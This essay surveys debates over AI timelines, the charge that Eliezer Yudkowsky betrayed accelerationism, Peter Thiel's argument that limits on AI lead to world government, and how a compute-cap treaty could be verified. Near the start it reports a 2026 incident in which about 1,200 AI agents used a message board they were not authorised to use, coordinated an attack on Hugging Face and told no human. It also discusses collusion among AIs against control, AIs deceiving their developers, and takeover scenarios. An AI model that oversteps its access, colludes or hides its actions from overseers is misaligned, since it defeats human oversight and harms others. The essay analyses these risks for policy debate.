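The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to become safer much as nuclear reactors did, because people learned from an accident and had years to act on it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he accepts that this view assumes defenders will be able to strengthen their protections step by step as AI improves, and that if this fails, there will be a clear warning before it is too late. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, replied that powerful misaligned systems might work together against human control, so people could not rely on some AIs to restrain others.

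Both Narayanan and Cotra could cite the OpenAI incident of July 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), about 1,200 agents got onto a message board they were not authorised to use and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was a clear warning that came early enough for people to act on, as Narayanan expected. But the agents had cooperated, as Cotra feared, and Sanders (2026) points out in *Pause AI Development NOW* that none of them told a human.

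A warning is more reassuring when there is more time to act on it. Ten years would be enough to rewrite a great deal of software and test several generations of safety methods. If AI is about to take over its own development, there may be only a year or two.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who answered Andreessen in 2023, used to expect advanced AI to take longer. He gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 in an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, according to its description, and early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

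AI's progress in mathematics did most to persuade Patel. In 2023, he recalls, a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that these systems prove things well but show little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel answers that they solved the problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI researchers mainly want to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model.

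He also cites evidence from inside the companies. After three months at Anthropic, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that measuring progress first requires choosing a measure the AI can't game, which is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are reasonable tests of ability, but neither would show whether a system was deceiving its developers. If Patel is right that AI speeds up whatever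 is easy to check, capabilities may well improve faster than safety.

Patel's new forecast doesn't commit him to supporting AI regulation or a pause. When Sanders called for an immediate pause in September 2026, he quoted Patel's description of the runaway agents. Patel answered that pausing then would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He thought a worldwide pause would be hard to sustain. He did support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to set off an intelligence explosion (a rapid spiral of self-improvement) were well monitored, aligned, and able to align their successors. He said this before he published the new forecast. If the forecast is right, the moment for such a pause is closer than he had thought, but by his own reasoning a pause called too early would still be a mistake.

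### Erdil, Kokotajlo and the case for waiting to pause

Ege Erdil, one of the writers who called stories of doom unfalsifiable, has also moved towards shorter timelines, though not as far. He and Tamay Besiroglu, his partner in a new company that aimed to automate all work, had earlier given Patel an interview headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American growth above 5% a year as about 2055 to 2060. By November 2026, when he was working at Google DeepMind, his median for full automation was 2040. The two dates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how far his view moved. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he had already admitted he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics, the subject that later changed Patel's view.

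In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed mainly about whether AIs could make ten years of progress in perhaps six months by improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips, finding better ways to use it. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

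Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless someone substantially slows the companies down.

The gap in their forecasts seems too small to explain this. Most people who saw a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years would be alarmed. But the two also disagreed about how such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current AIs are mostly pleasant. Suppose one person sees a 20% chance of an explosion and a 10% chance that it would end badly, while another sees a 50% chance of an explosion and a 70% chance that it would end badly. The first puts the risk of disaster at 2% and the second at 35%. Most of that difference comes from how they expect the AIs to behave rather than from how soon they expect them.

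They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be needed to make superintelligence go well. Erdil therefore wants to keep the option of a treaty open, though he thinks it is too early for one.

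## How AI safety figures answered the charge of betrayal

Patel and Erdil revised their forecasts in public, and hardly anyone accused them of betrayal. Eliezer Yudkowsky has faced more such accusations. As a teenager he wanted people to build a superhuman AI as fast as they could, and he now wants a treaty to stop them. To call that a betrayal, his accusers have to show that he dropped a principle and didn't just change his mind about a fact, and their case would be stronger if they had once been on his side.

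### Which accusers were ever allies

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Peter Thiel began funding it in 2005, and a year later he and Yudkowsky launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which draws on a book about Sam Altman. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a longevity site and not a strong source, reports that the foundation gave MIRI more than $1,627,000 and that Thiel joined the institute's advisory board.

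By 2025 Thiel was giving lectures on the Antichrist in which Yudkowsky served as an example of "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". But Thiel's money had arrived about four years after Yudkowsky began writing about how an AI could turn out hostile. Thiel was paying for an institute that meant to build a safe AI before somebody else built a dangerous one. He can fairly complain that it gave up on building, but he can't complain that nobody had mentioned the danger. (A hostile reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) counts the connection against Yudkowsky, as one of several unsavoury admirers.)

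Max More and Giulio Prisco belonged to the same movement as Yudkowsky, though More complained in 2023 that the doomers had the odds wrong, not that they had changed sides. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) makes the charge of changing sides more plainly. The reviewer, who had followed Yudkowsky since the extropian mailing list, calls his change of position a "U-turn" and prefers "the original Yudkowsky". The reviewer says the charitable explanation is that Yudkowsky thought about it a lot and changed his mind, but doesn't spell out the uncharitable ones.

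Yudkowsky did not betray Marc Andreessen or Guillaume Verdon, since there is no sign that either was ever his ally. By Verdon's own account, his circle was making fun of AI safety before e/acc had a name. Both men may still be right that Yudkowsky abandoned a principle, because an outsider can notice that as well as a friend can.

### What Yudkowsky wrote before 2023

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay to fellow transhumanists in a message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. In a version that the Mindplex reviewer quotes, he added that any problems after that were "not ours to solve". A month later he assured a correspondent that superintelligences would be ethical and "won't knock us off". He reasoned that such minds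 would know if human lives had objective meaning. If they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether people got "ground up for spare atoms".

Three years later, Yudkowsky still wanted AI to advance quickly, but by then he was frightened of nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a self-improving AI built before it arrived, by 2010 or preferably 2005. He told sympathisers to oppose AI regulation and to evade it if it passed. He wrote that the project might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He also wanted to keep computer chips improving, because the plan depended on cheap computing power.

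Yudkowsky's objections to regulation were largely practical. When a correspondent suggested that governments might ban the tools of nanotechnology, Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Principle of Nonsuppression* that Iraq might then get nanotechnology before the United States did, and that AI projects under threat of suppression would work in secret, where the public could not correct their mistakes. He signed the message "Voting for Libertarians". Yet he also wrote that if other people succeeded in regulating AI, he might have "no choice but to push for regulations on nanotechnology", presumably so that nanotechnology did not arrive before AI. This suggests that he did not think regulation was wrong in itself.

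By the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) no longer assumed that a superior mind would be kind. He asked whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and set out to design a friendly one.

His opinion of the state had not changed. He expected any AI rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and he thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard found this naive. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard argued that companies and governments would decide what the largest AIs valued, and would choose profit and military power. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development, and he accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process". Hibbard was criticizing the most prominent safety advocate for roughly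 the opposite of statism, twenty years before accelerationists called safety advocates statists.

Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of his thinking in those years in a chapter he wrote in 2006 for a book on global catastrophes, published in 2008. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only a talented team with enough money, a majoritarian strategy needs most people or most governments, and a unanimous strategy fails if a single group defects. He thought halting a technology tended to require unanimity, which he called impossible. When one defector can ruin everything, he wrote, waiting is like dealing cards from a deck, because the ace of clubs eventually turns up.

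He therefore preferred a local strategy, in which somebody builds the first powerful AI and makes it friendly. But he thought legislation might be enough if no single AI could pull far ahead of all the others. His examples were requiring researchers to report publicly how they would keep their AIs friendly, and penalising those whose AIs caused damage. The reporting requirement is close to the law California passed in 2025.

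Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), still thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. The alternative was for somebody trustworthy to build the AI, and the institute had itself in mind. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a critic who had argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2004 says the plan would have given a small group world-altering power, which most of the world would never have accepted. The critic also blames the plan for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race and making it harder for advocates of a pause to be heard. In the comments, someone who had spent a decade around MIRI's researchers remembers the plan as mostly technical research and building up a field. If the critic's version is right, libertarians started objecting strangely late, since a few programmers preparing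 to remake the world without asking anyone sounds at least as alarming as a treaty.

### What changed

Most safety advocates came late to the idea of slowing AI. In an August 2022 essay released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander compared the field to a world where oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one happy "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. That December, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace complained that the people around her took little interest in a slowdown. One objection she took from Alexander was that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and so lose an arms race. A few months later, Tyler Cowen and Max More made much the same argument against safety advocates.

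In 1999 Yudkowsky was planning how to hide from laws restricting AI, but in March 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban, enforced by inspections and, if nothing else works, military force. According to the Mindplex reviewer, they would make it illegal to publish another advance like the 2017 paper that led to today's language models, or to keep nine of the most powerful AI chips unmonitored in a garage.

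Yudkowsky has therefore completely changed his means while keeping nearly the same goal. In a footnote that the same reviewer quotes, he and Soares say that life from Earth "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder", but not in such a rush that it commits suicide. Critics on the left have noticed this too. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* complains that the two men are not really opposed to building superintelligence. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that they are Luddites who want to stop all science. Yudkowsky did give up his teenage indifference to whether humans survive, but few people would want him to return to it.

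The means changed because the local strategy failed. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* cites new evidence about the difficulty of alignment as the main reason MIRI abandoned its plan. That left Yudkowsky recommending a kind of strategy he had once called impossible, which is awkward for him. He has two possible defences. The first is that training a frontier model now takes a very large data centre full of chips that only a few companies can make, so there are fewer possible defectors and governments can find them more easily. The second is that the halt need not last forever. A participant in the same discussion understands Yudkowsky to be hoping for an extra decade or two at best. If each year brought a 2% chance that somebody would evade the ban and build a superintelligence, the ban would have about a 67% chance of holding for twenty years but only a 13% chance of holding for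 a century. The risk of evasion is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a temporary ban.

### The "one exception" reply

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of hating technology in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on their book's website. They say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If an invention endangers only customers who understand the risk, they would let those customers decide. They would even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders, and cite industrialising London, where heavy coal burning gave many people lung disease. They say AI is different because of its "scope", since its developers are gambling with the entire human species.

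This goes much further than most defenders of regulation would, and further than some libertarians, who would say that the coal burners owed their neighbours compensation.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the same site, adds that the Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying medicines than it saves, that zoning makes housing too expensive and that onerous rules essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. It says the proposed ban could leave existing chatbots and self-driving cars alone, and could allow medical AI that had proper oversight and avoided "dangerous generality". If people fear that all this would slow the world down too much, it recommends "speeding the world up somewhere else".

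Yudkowsky was attacking slow drug approval in 2008, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI safety figures invented these opinions after 2023 as an alibi. In 2016, when he had been worried about AI for some fifteen years, Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky replied that one test for libertarians is whether someone imagining power thinks first of the laws they would pass or the laws they would repeal. He said he was not an absolute libertarian, but he mostly wanted to repeal things.

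Others can make the same reply. Alexander has criticised the Food and Drug Administration for years, and his joke that AI is the one problem suited to obstructionists depends on his disliking them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk nearly every week, also founded Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that takes the pro-growth position of seeking to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that makes it expensive to ship goods between American ports.

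### Whether an exception stays an exception

Critics can answer that every restriction begins as an exception, and that lawmakers will not stop where Yudkowsky would like. Yudkowsky himself warned in the 1999 message that anyone who lobbied for a law against nanotechnology would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". He doubted that anyone could frighten politicians about one technology without their noticing the others.

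His and Soares's list of badly regulated industries also helps the critics. The two writers mock the states for requiring a licence to style hair. If governments overregulate medicine, housing, reactors and hairdressing, it is hard to see why they would write a narrow, sensible law about AI.

A further difficulty with the ban is that researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. If eight chips is the right limit today and the computing power needed for a dangerous system halves every year, the limit would have to fall to one chip in three years, and the law would then reach ordinary hobbyists. Yudkowsky joked about this trend in his 2006 chapter, where "Moore's Law of Mad Science" lowers the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world by one point every eighteen months. To keep the limit on chips loose, a government would have to stop research into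 training with less computing power, which is presumably why he and Soares want to ban the papers as well. So the exception covers one technology, but enforcing it means controlling a general-purpose machine and some of what people may publish about mathematics and programming.

*Can a technology really be stopped?* partly concedes the charge. It says that a ban on developing more capable AI systems could be narrow if inspectors had a good way to verify that nobody was using chips for that purpose. The worse the verification, the more the ban would have to restrict what people could do with AI.

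The Mindplex reviewer says that one very smart person could make a breakthrough with a single chip, or none, so if governments outlaw AI, "only outlaws will have AI". If that's true, a ban would fail, but nobody could keep a dangerous AI from a careless or malicious person either, which is worrying. The reviewer isn't troubled by this because they expect a superintelligence to have room for compassion, as Yudkowsky did in 1996.

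There are historical examples on both sides. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition, and by the 1990s its export rules had spread from military codes to ordinary web browsers. Relaxing them took years of lobbying and lawsuits. On the other hand, inspectors visit civilian factories under the chemical weapons treaty, and the chemical industry has still done well. The treaty works partly because it lists particular chemicals and there are limited quantities to count. AI chips can be counted too, but algorithms can be copied like encryption software, so an AI ban would probably spread more easily than the chemical one did.

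Yudkowsky has also extended the exception to economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he recalled growing up believing that economic growth was perhaps most of what made the modern world better than the Middle Ages, but he now thought slower growth was "good news" for friendly AI (FAI). *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains his reasoning. Safety research depends more on insights that build on one another, so it benefits less than other AI research when a richer world has more people working in parallel.

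By that logic, safety advocates should hope for a weaker economy, as accelerationists suspect they do. The later advice to speed up everything else, which looks like a reversal, makes sense if a treaty has already stopped frontier AI, because growth elsewhere could then do little to speed it up. Without the treaty, the 2013 argument still applies. Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for growth is therefore more conditional than the "one exception" reply suggests.

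The rejoinder is right that a ban would probably expand, and anyone proposing one should count that against it. But this does not show that a ban would do more harm than good. Even a clumsy ban that hurts a lot of ordinary computing is worth accepting for someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but not for someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand. The objection is also much weaker against a law that only makes companies publish their safety plans, since that law could expand quite a lot before it forbade anything.

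### Whether critics answer the argument about risk

Some critics of AI safety advocates have addressed the argument that AI might kill everyone, although advocates often complain that critics only attack their motives. The complaint is accurate about the Antichrist lectures and most of Andreessen's manifesto, but MIRI itself published some of the evidence against it as a general claim. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long argument, which began in 2008, over whether a single AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond everything else, an event they called "foom".

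A 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib, a libertarian economics site, went through his premises one by one. The writer agreed that an AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was nearly certain of winning, but rejected "rapid capability gain", at least in spirit, arguing that Robin Hanson had won the foom debate. Arguments should be answered this way, because both sides then know which premise to discuss next.

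Barnett and colleagues also wanted to engage with the safety advocates' case, but complained in 2025 that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. Safety advocates are partly to blame for this, because critics can't refute a case that each supporter states differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who think humanity can't stop the race are "simply failing to understand" that everyone would die. Some of them surely are, but a person can also understand the claim and think it false, or think it true and still expect governments to fail.

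### Worried people who don't want a pause

Much of the disagreement with MIRI comes from people who also fear an AI takeover. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, most researchers who think AI might take over the world are much less convinced that one system will race ahead uncontrollably. Even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, predicts that several rival AIs will become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them. People who expect those chances have less reason to demand a ban before the first one arises.

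Some AI safety advocates want to slow AI development without stopping it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, written after the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for this. But a slower pace would still be a gamble if it ignored how well people understood the latest systems, and a response to the proposal argued for waiting at each stage until there was broad agreement that scientists understood them. Others would stop dangerous AI everywhere at once if they could, but oppose a halt in one country because a less careful developer might take the lead.

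Some safety advocates distrust the state about as much as Thierer does. They are sure that Washington could overwhelm AI companies with legal and compliance work. Much safety research happens inside those companies, so they doubt it would be spared and suspect it might suffer most. When they compare Anthropic's recent behaviour with the American government's, they do not wish the government had more control.

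## Whether limits on AI would lead to world government

Peter Thiel, who funded Yudkowsky's institute before he turned against it, thinks that limits on AI would lead to a world government. The founders of e/acc feared the same thing in 2022. Anyone who distrusts Washington has even more reason to distrust a world government, because nobody could move away from it.

### Thiel's argument

Thiel set out his case at length in October 2024, in a two-part interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. It has four steps:

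1. Since 1945 people have had technology that could destroy the world. Nuclear weapons came first, and engineered diseases or AI may be next.
2. People who are frightened enough will give up almost anything for "peace and safety", a phrase Thiel takes from St Paul.
3. Only a power that covers the whole world could supply that safety, because a single country that carries on could ruin it.
4. Such a power would be a tyranny, it would stop progress, and nobody could undo it.

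Thiel told Robinson there was "some truth" to all the fears about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI and the environment. He also thought "the effective altruists are winning the argument" about AI in Silicon Valley. He objects that they leave totalitarian world government off their list of dangers, though he considers it as big a risk as any of the others. Safety advocates have no good reason to leave it off, since it fits their own definition of existential risk.

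In the second half of the Hoover Institution interview, he said controlling AI would take so much power because somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous system. He compared the result to "East Germany with no escape". A world government would have no rival to check it, and people could not leave for somewhere with lower taxes. Like Pethokoukis, he expects politics to turn nasty in a world without growth.

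Thiel repeated the argument in 2025 to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him calling one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks. Cannon (2025) reports in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* that Thiel also blamed decades of stagnation on an anxiety about growth that began in the 1970s. On this account, fear has already slowed technological progress, and a world state would halt it.

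In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco. Gizmodo reported that he said the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) adds that he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". The Week's *Religion* describes a milder claim, that people who ask for stricter global rules could help create a government which the Antichrist would then use, and they could do so even if they would hate the result. Readers can check the stronger claim, that Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue for world government, against what the two have written.

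### The theology and the politics

Thiel presents much of this as an interpretation of prophecy. He starts from two works of fiction, by Vladimir Solovyov (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson (1907), in which a charming humanitarian comes to rule the world. He thinks both fail to explain why people submit. His answer is that since the atom bomb, a ruler could win power by "talking about Armageddon all the time".

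None of the four steps depends on scripture, and an atheist could accept them all, but the religion suggests that the tyrant will look like a benefactor and gives Thiel a reason to look for a way out. A 1946 propaganda film offered the choice of "One World or None", which favors one world because nobody wants none. "Antichrist or Armageddon" is the same choice with both options made bad. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe answer "Neither". They don't say what the third way is, beyond praying for new miracles and new technologies, and the lectures offered no formula either.

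Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that the theory closes the debate, since nobody can calmly discuss the details of a rule with someone they consider a legionnaire of the Antichrist. He overstates the politics in Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng, mentions AI once and names no AI safety advocate.

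Yudkowsky replied only to the theology. According to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, he told the Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief. They may well be right, but the political argument doesn't depend on whether Thiel's theology is conventional.

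### Whether fear produces a world state

The weakest step in the argument is the one from fear to world government, because fear of nuclear weapons did not lead to one. After the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atom bomb, agreed that without world government there would be no permanent peace, and that without peace there would be atomic war. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control the most dangerous atomic facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the two powers eventually settled for treaties. In the eighty years since, there has been no world government and no nuclear war.

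The 2020 pandemic frightened people everywhere, and governments took sweeping powers, as Thiel would expect. But they took those powers within their own countries and closed their borders to one another. When members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, they specified that it gave the organisation no authority over national laws. Two cases don't prove much, and the world may have been lucky with nuclear weapons. Still, they suggest that frightened people turn first to their own governments.

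Thiel also argues that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because no one is worried about the Antichrist. This lack of worry may be a reason to study a danger, but it is not evidence of how likely the danger is.

Thiel's best example is tax. In the lectures he complained of an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" that had grown up since 2000. States built it without a world government. They signed agreements with one another, and the United States used its power over the banking system to press reluctant states, until it became hard to hide money almost anywhere. A treaty on AI could grow in the same way, and the lack of a world parliament would matter little to the people it constrained. But control of the tax machinery is still divided among many governments that disagree with one another. By Thiel's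 own account, the United States stays outside the reporting standard that almost every other country has adopted.

### The texts that critics cite

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good for people) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, he asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that states today cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everybody condemns or solve global problems together, and that some people would destroy the world if they could. The hypothesis is that if invention continues under these conditions, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely.

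The remedy depends on who could do the damage. If anyone in a garage could do it, Bostrom thinks states would need extremely effective policing, and he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" whose cameras and microphones feed a computer. If only powerful states could do it, and each feared striking second, tagging individuals would be useless and the states would need effective global governance.

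Bostrom counts the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer as a reason for adopting them, but says the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that both measures could entrench a despot. Bayeslord left out the condition when he read the paper as recommending a world government with total surveillance. But a reader who thinks a black ball is likely will take from the paper a recommendation close to the one bayeslord feared.

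In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky recommended an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would agree to track every AI chip sold and to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky later stressed that he meant conventional strikes to enforce an agreement, not a nuclear first strike.

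The article does not propose a world parliament, police force or tax. It does propose that some states use force against a country that never signed an agreement, and people in that country might not care whether this counts as world government. But the proposal is about when to risk a war, and the best objections to it concern that war.

The third text is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group. In one of its two endings, countries join "a highly-federalized world government under United Nations branding but obvious US control". The scenario is a prediction of one way things might go, and the group says it does not endorse many of the actions in it. The order of events also does not fit Thiel's argument. The slowdown in that ending is brief, and the world government comes around 2030, after an American company has built a superintelligence that does what people want and no other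 country can resist American power. The world government therefore results from winning the AI race, and a treaty limiting AI might reduce that danger.

Thiel says these people "argue for world government to stop science." That is wrong about Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to stop one branch of science. It is partly right about Bostrom, who gives a reason for global governance but does not want to end science.

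### What a treaty would have to watch

Whether limits on AI need a world government depends mostly on what inspectors have to look at. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the most detailed answer. They work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and their draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It would set these limits:

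- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Training that uses fewer than 10^22 operations is free of control.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

Yudkowsky and Soares would set the limit on chips at eight. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

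Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because so few factories make them. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. At first, inspectors would need continual access to the buildings. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could later do some of this checking.

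The draft would not require anyone to log keystrokes. It would not cover laptops, and hardly any household owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But the ban is strict enough that companies could not train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much training as the draft would permit, though they could keep using R1 itself.

The limits also leave a gap. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a small company with sixteen unmonitored chips could reach 10^22 operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in about a week. Reaching 10^24, the threshold for the outright ban, would take about two years.

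Scher and colleagues accept Thiel's premise that a halt has to reach every country, but disagree with him about the power this requires. They estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between America and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their proposed agreement has an executive council that begins with only the United States and China, and each country would verify the other's compliance itself. Either could withdraw, so the system would keep a rivalry that Thiel's world state would lack.

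Other countries would live under rules that two powers could change without them. That is closer to a cartel than to a world government, though people in countries such as India or Brazil might not like it much better. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think this risk is smaller than the risk on the present course.

The draft treaty's limits on research are the hardest part to reconcile with a free society. They would forbid work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to catch it. American law provides a precedent, having treated facts about the design of nuclear weapons as secret since 1946, even when a private citizen works them out. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing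 an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. So one country can restrict research without a world government, but not very reliably.

### The record of weapons inspections

The 2023 draft borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have both operated for decades without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred inspectors, who count nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and try to detect whether enough material for a bomb (eight kilograms of plutonium, by the agency's measure) has gone missing. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but can't punish them.

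States enforce limits themselves when they choose to. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. States have thus already done to nuclear sites what Yudkowsky proposes for data centres. This enforcement was violent and selective, but it did not require a world government.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record for its purpose. Since it came into force in 1970, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built bombs. Four countries in 56 years is about 7% a year, and at that rate the chance of going twenty years without another country building one is 23%. Of the four, only North Korea belonged to the treaty while it worked towards a bomb. If only North Korea is counted, the rate falls below 2% a year and the chance rises to about 70%. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on getting the holdouts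 to join, and the bullying would probably start with them.

By 2023, members of the chemical weapons convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, used the nerve gas sarin again in 2017. That was an atrocity, but the world survived it, so the convention was still worth having. Someone who believes that a single superintelligence would kill everyone can't tolerate even one such failure. For a treaty to have a 95% chance of lasting twenty years, its risk of failure must be only about 0.26% each year, far lower than the nuclear treaty's failure rate. People who are more certain of doom therefore need a more intrusive treaty.

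Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium. Making bomb fuel takes special plants, and fuel for an ordinary power station won't explode like a bomb. But the same chip can run a hospital's chatbot and later train a forbidden model, so counting chips is not enough to enforce a limit. Anyone who steals a trained model can also copy it like any other file, whereas a country has to build each bomb separately.

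### If training gets cheaper

Only a few companies can now build the most capable models, so AI resembles Bostrom's case of a few powerful actors. Cheap training would move it towards his case of the person in the garage. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

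Somebody who secretly ran the 16 permitted chips for a year could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations. The table shows how long it would be before that many operations could train a dangerous model.

| Operations a dangerous model needs today | If the need halves every 8 months | If research limits slow this to every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3 years | 13 years |
| 10^26 | 5 years | 23 years |
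| 10^27 | 7 years | 33 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, but the date depends more on how fast the requirement halves. A hundredfold error in today's requirement moves the date by only about four years at the recent pace, while slowing the research delays it by ten years or more in every row.

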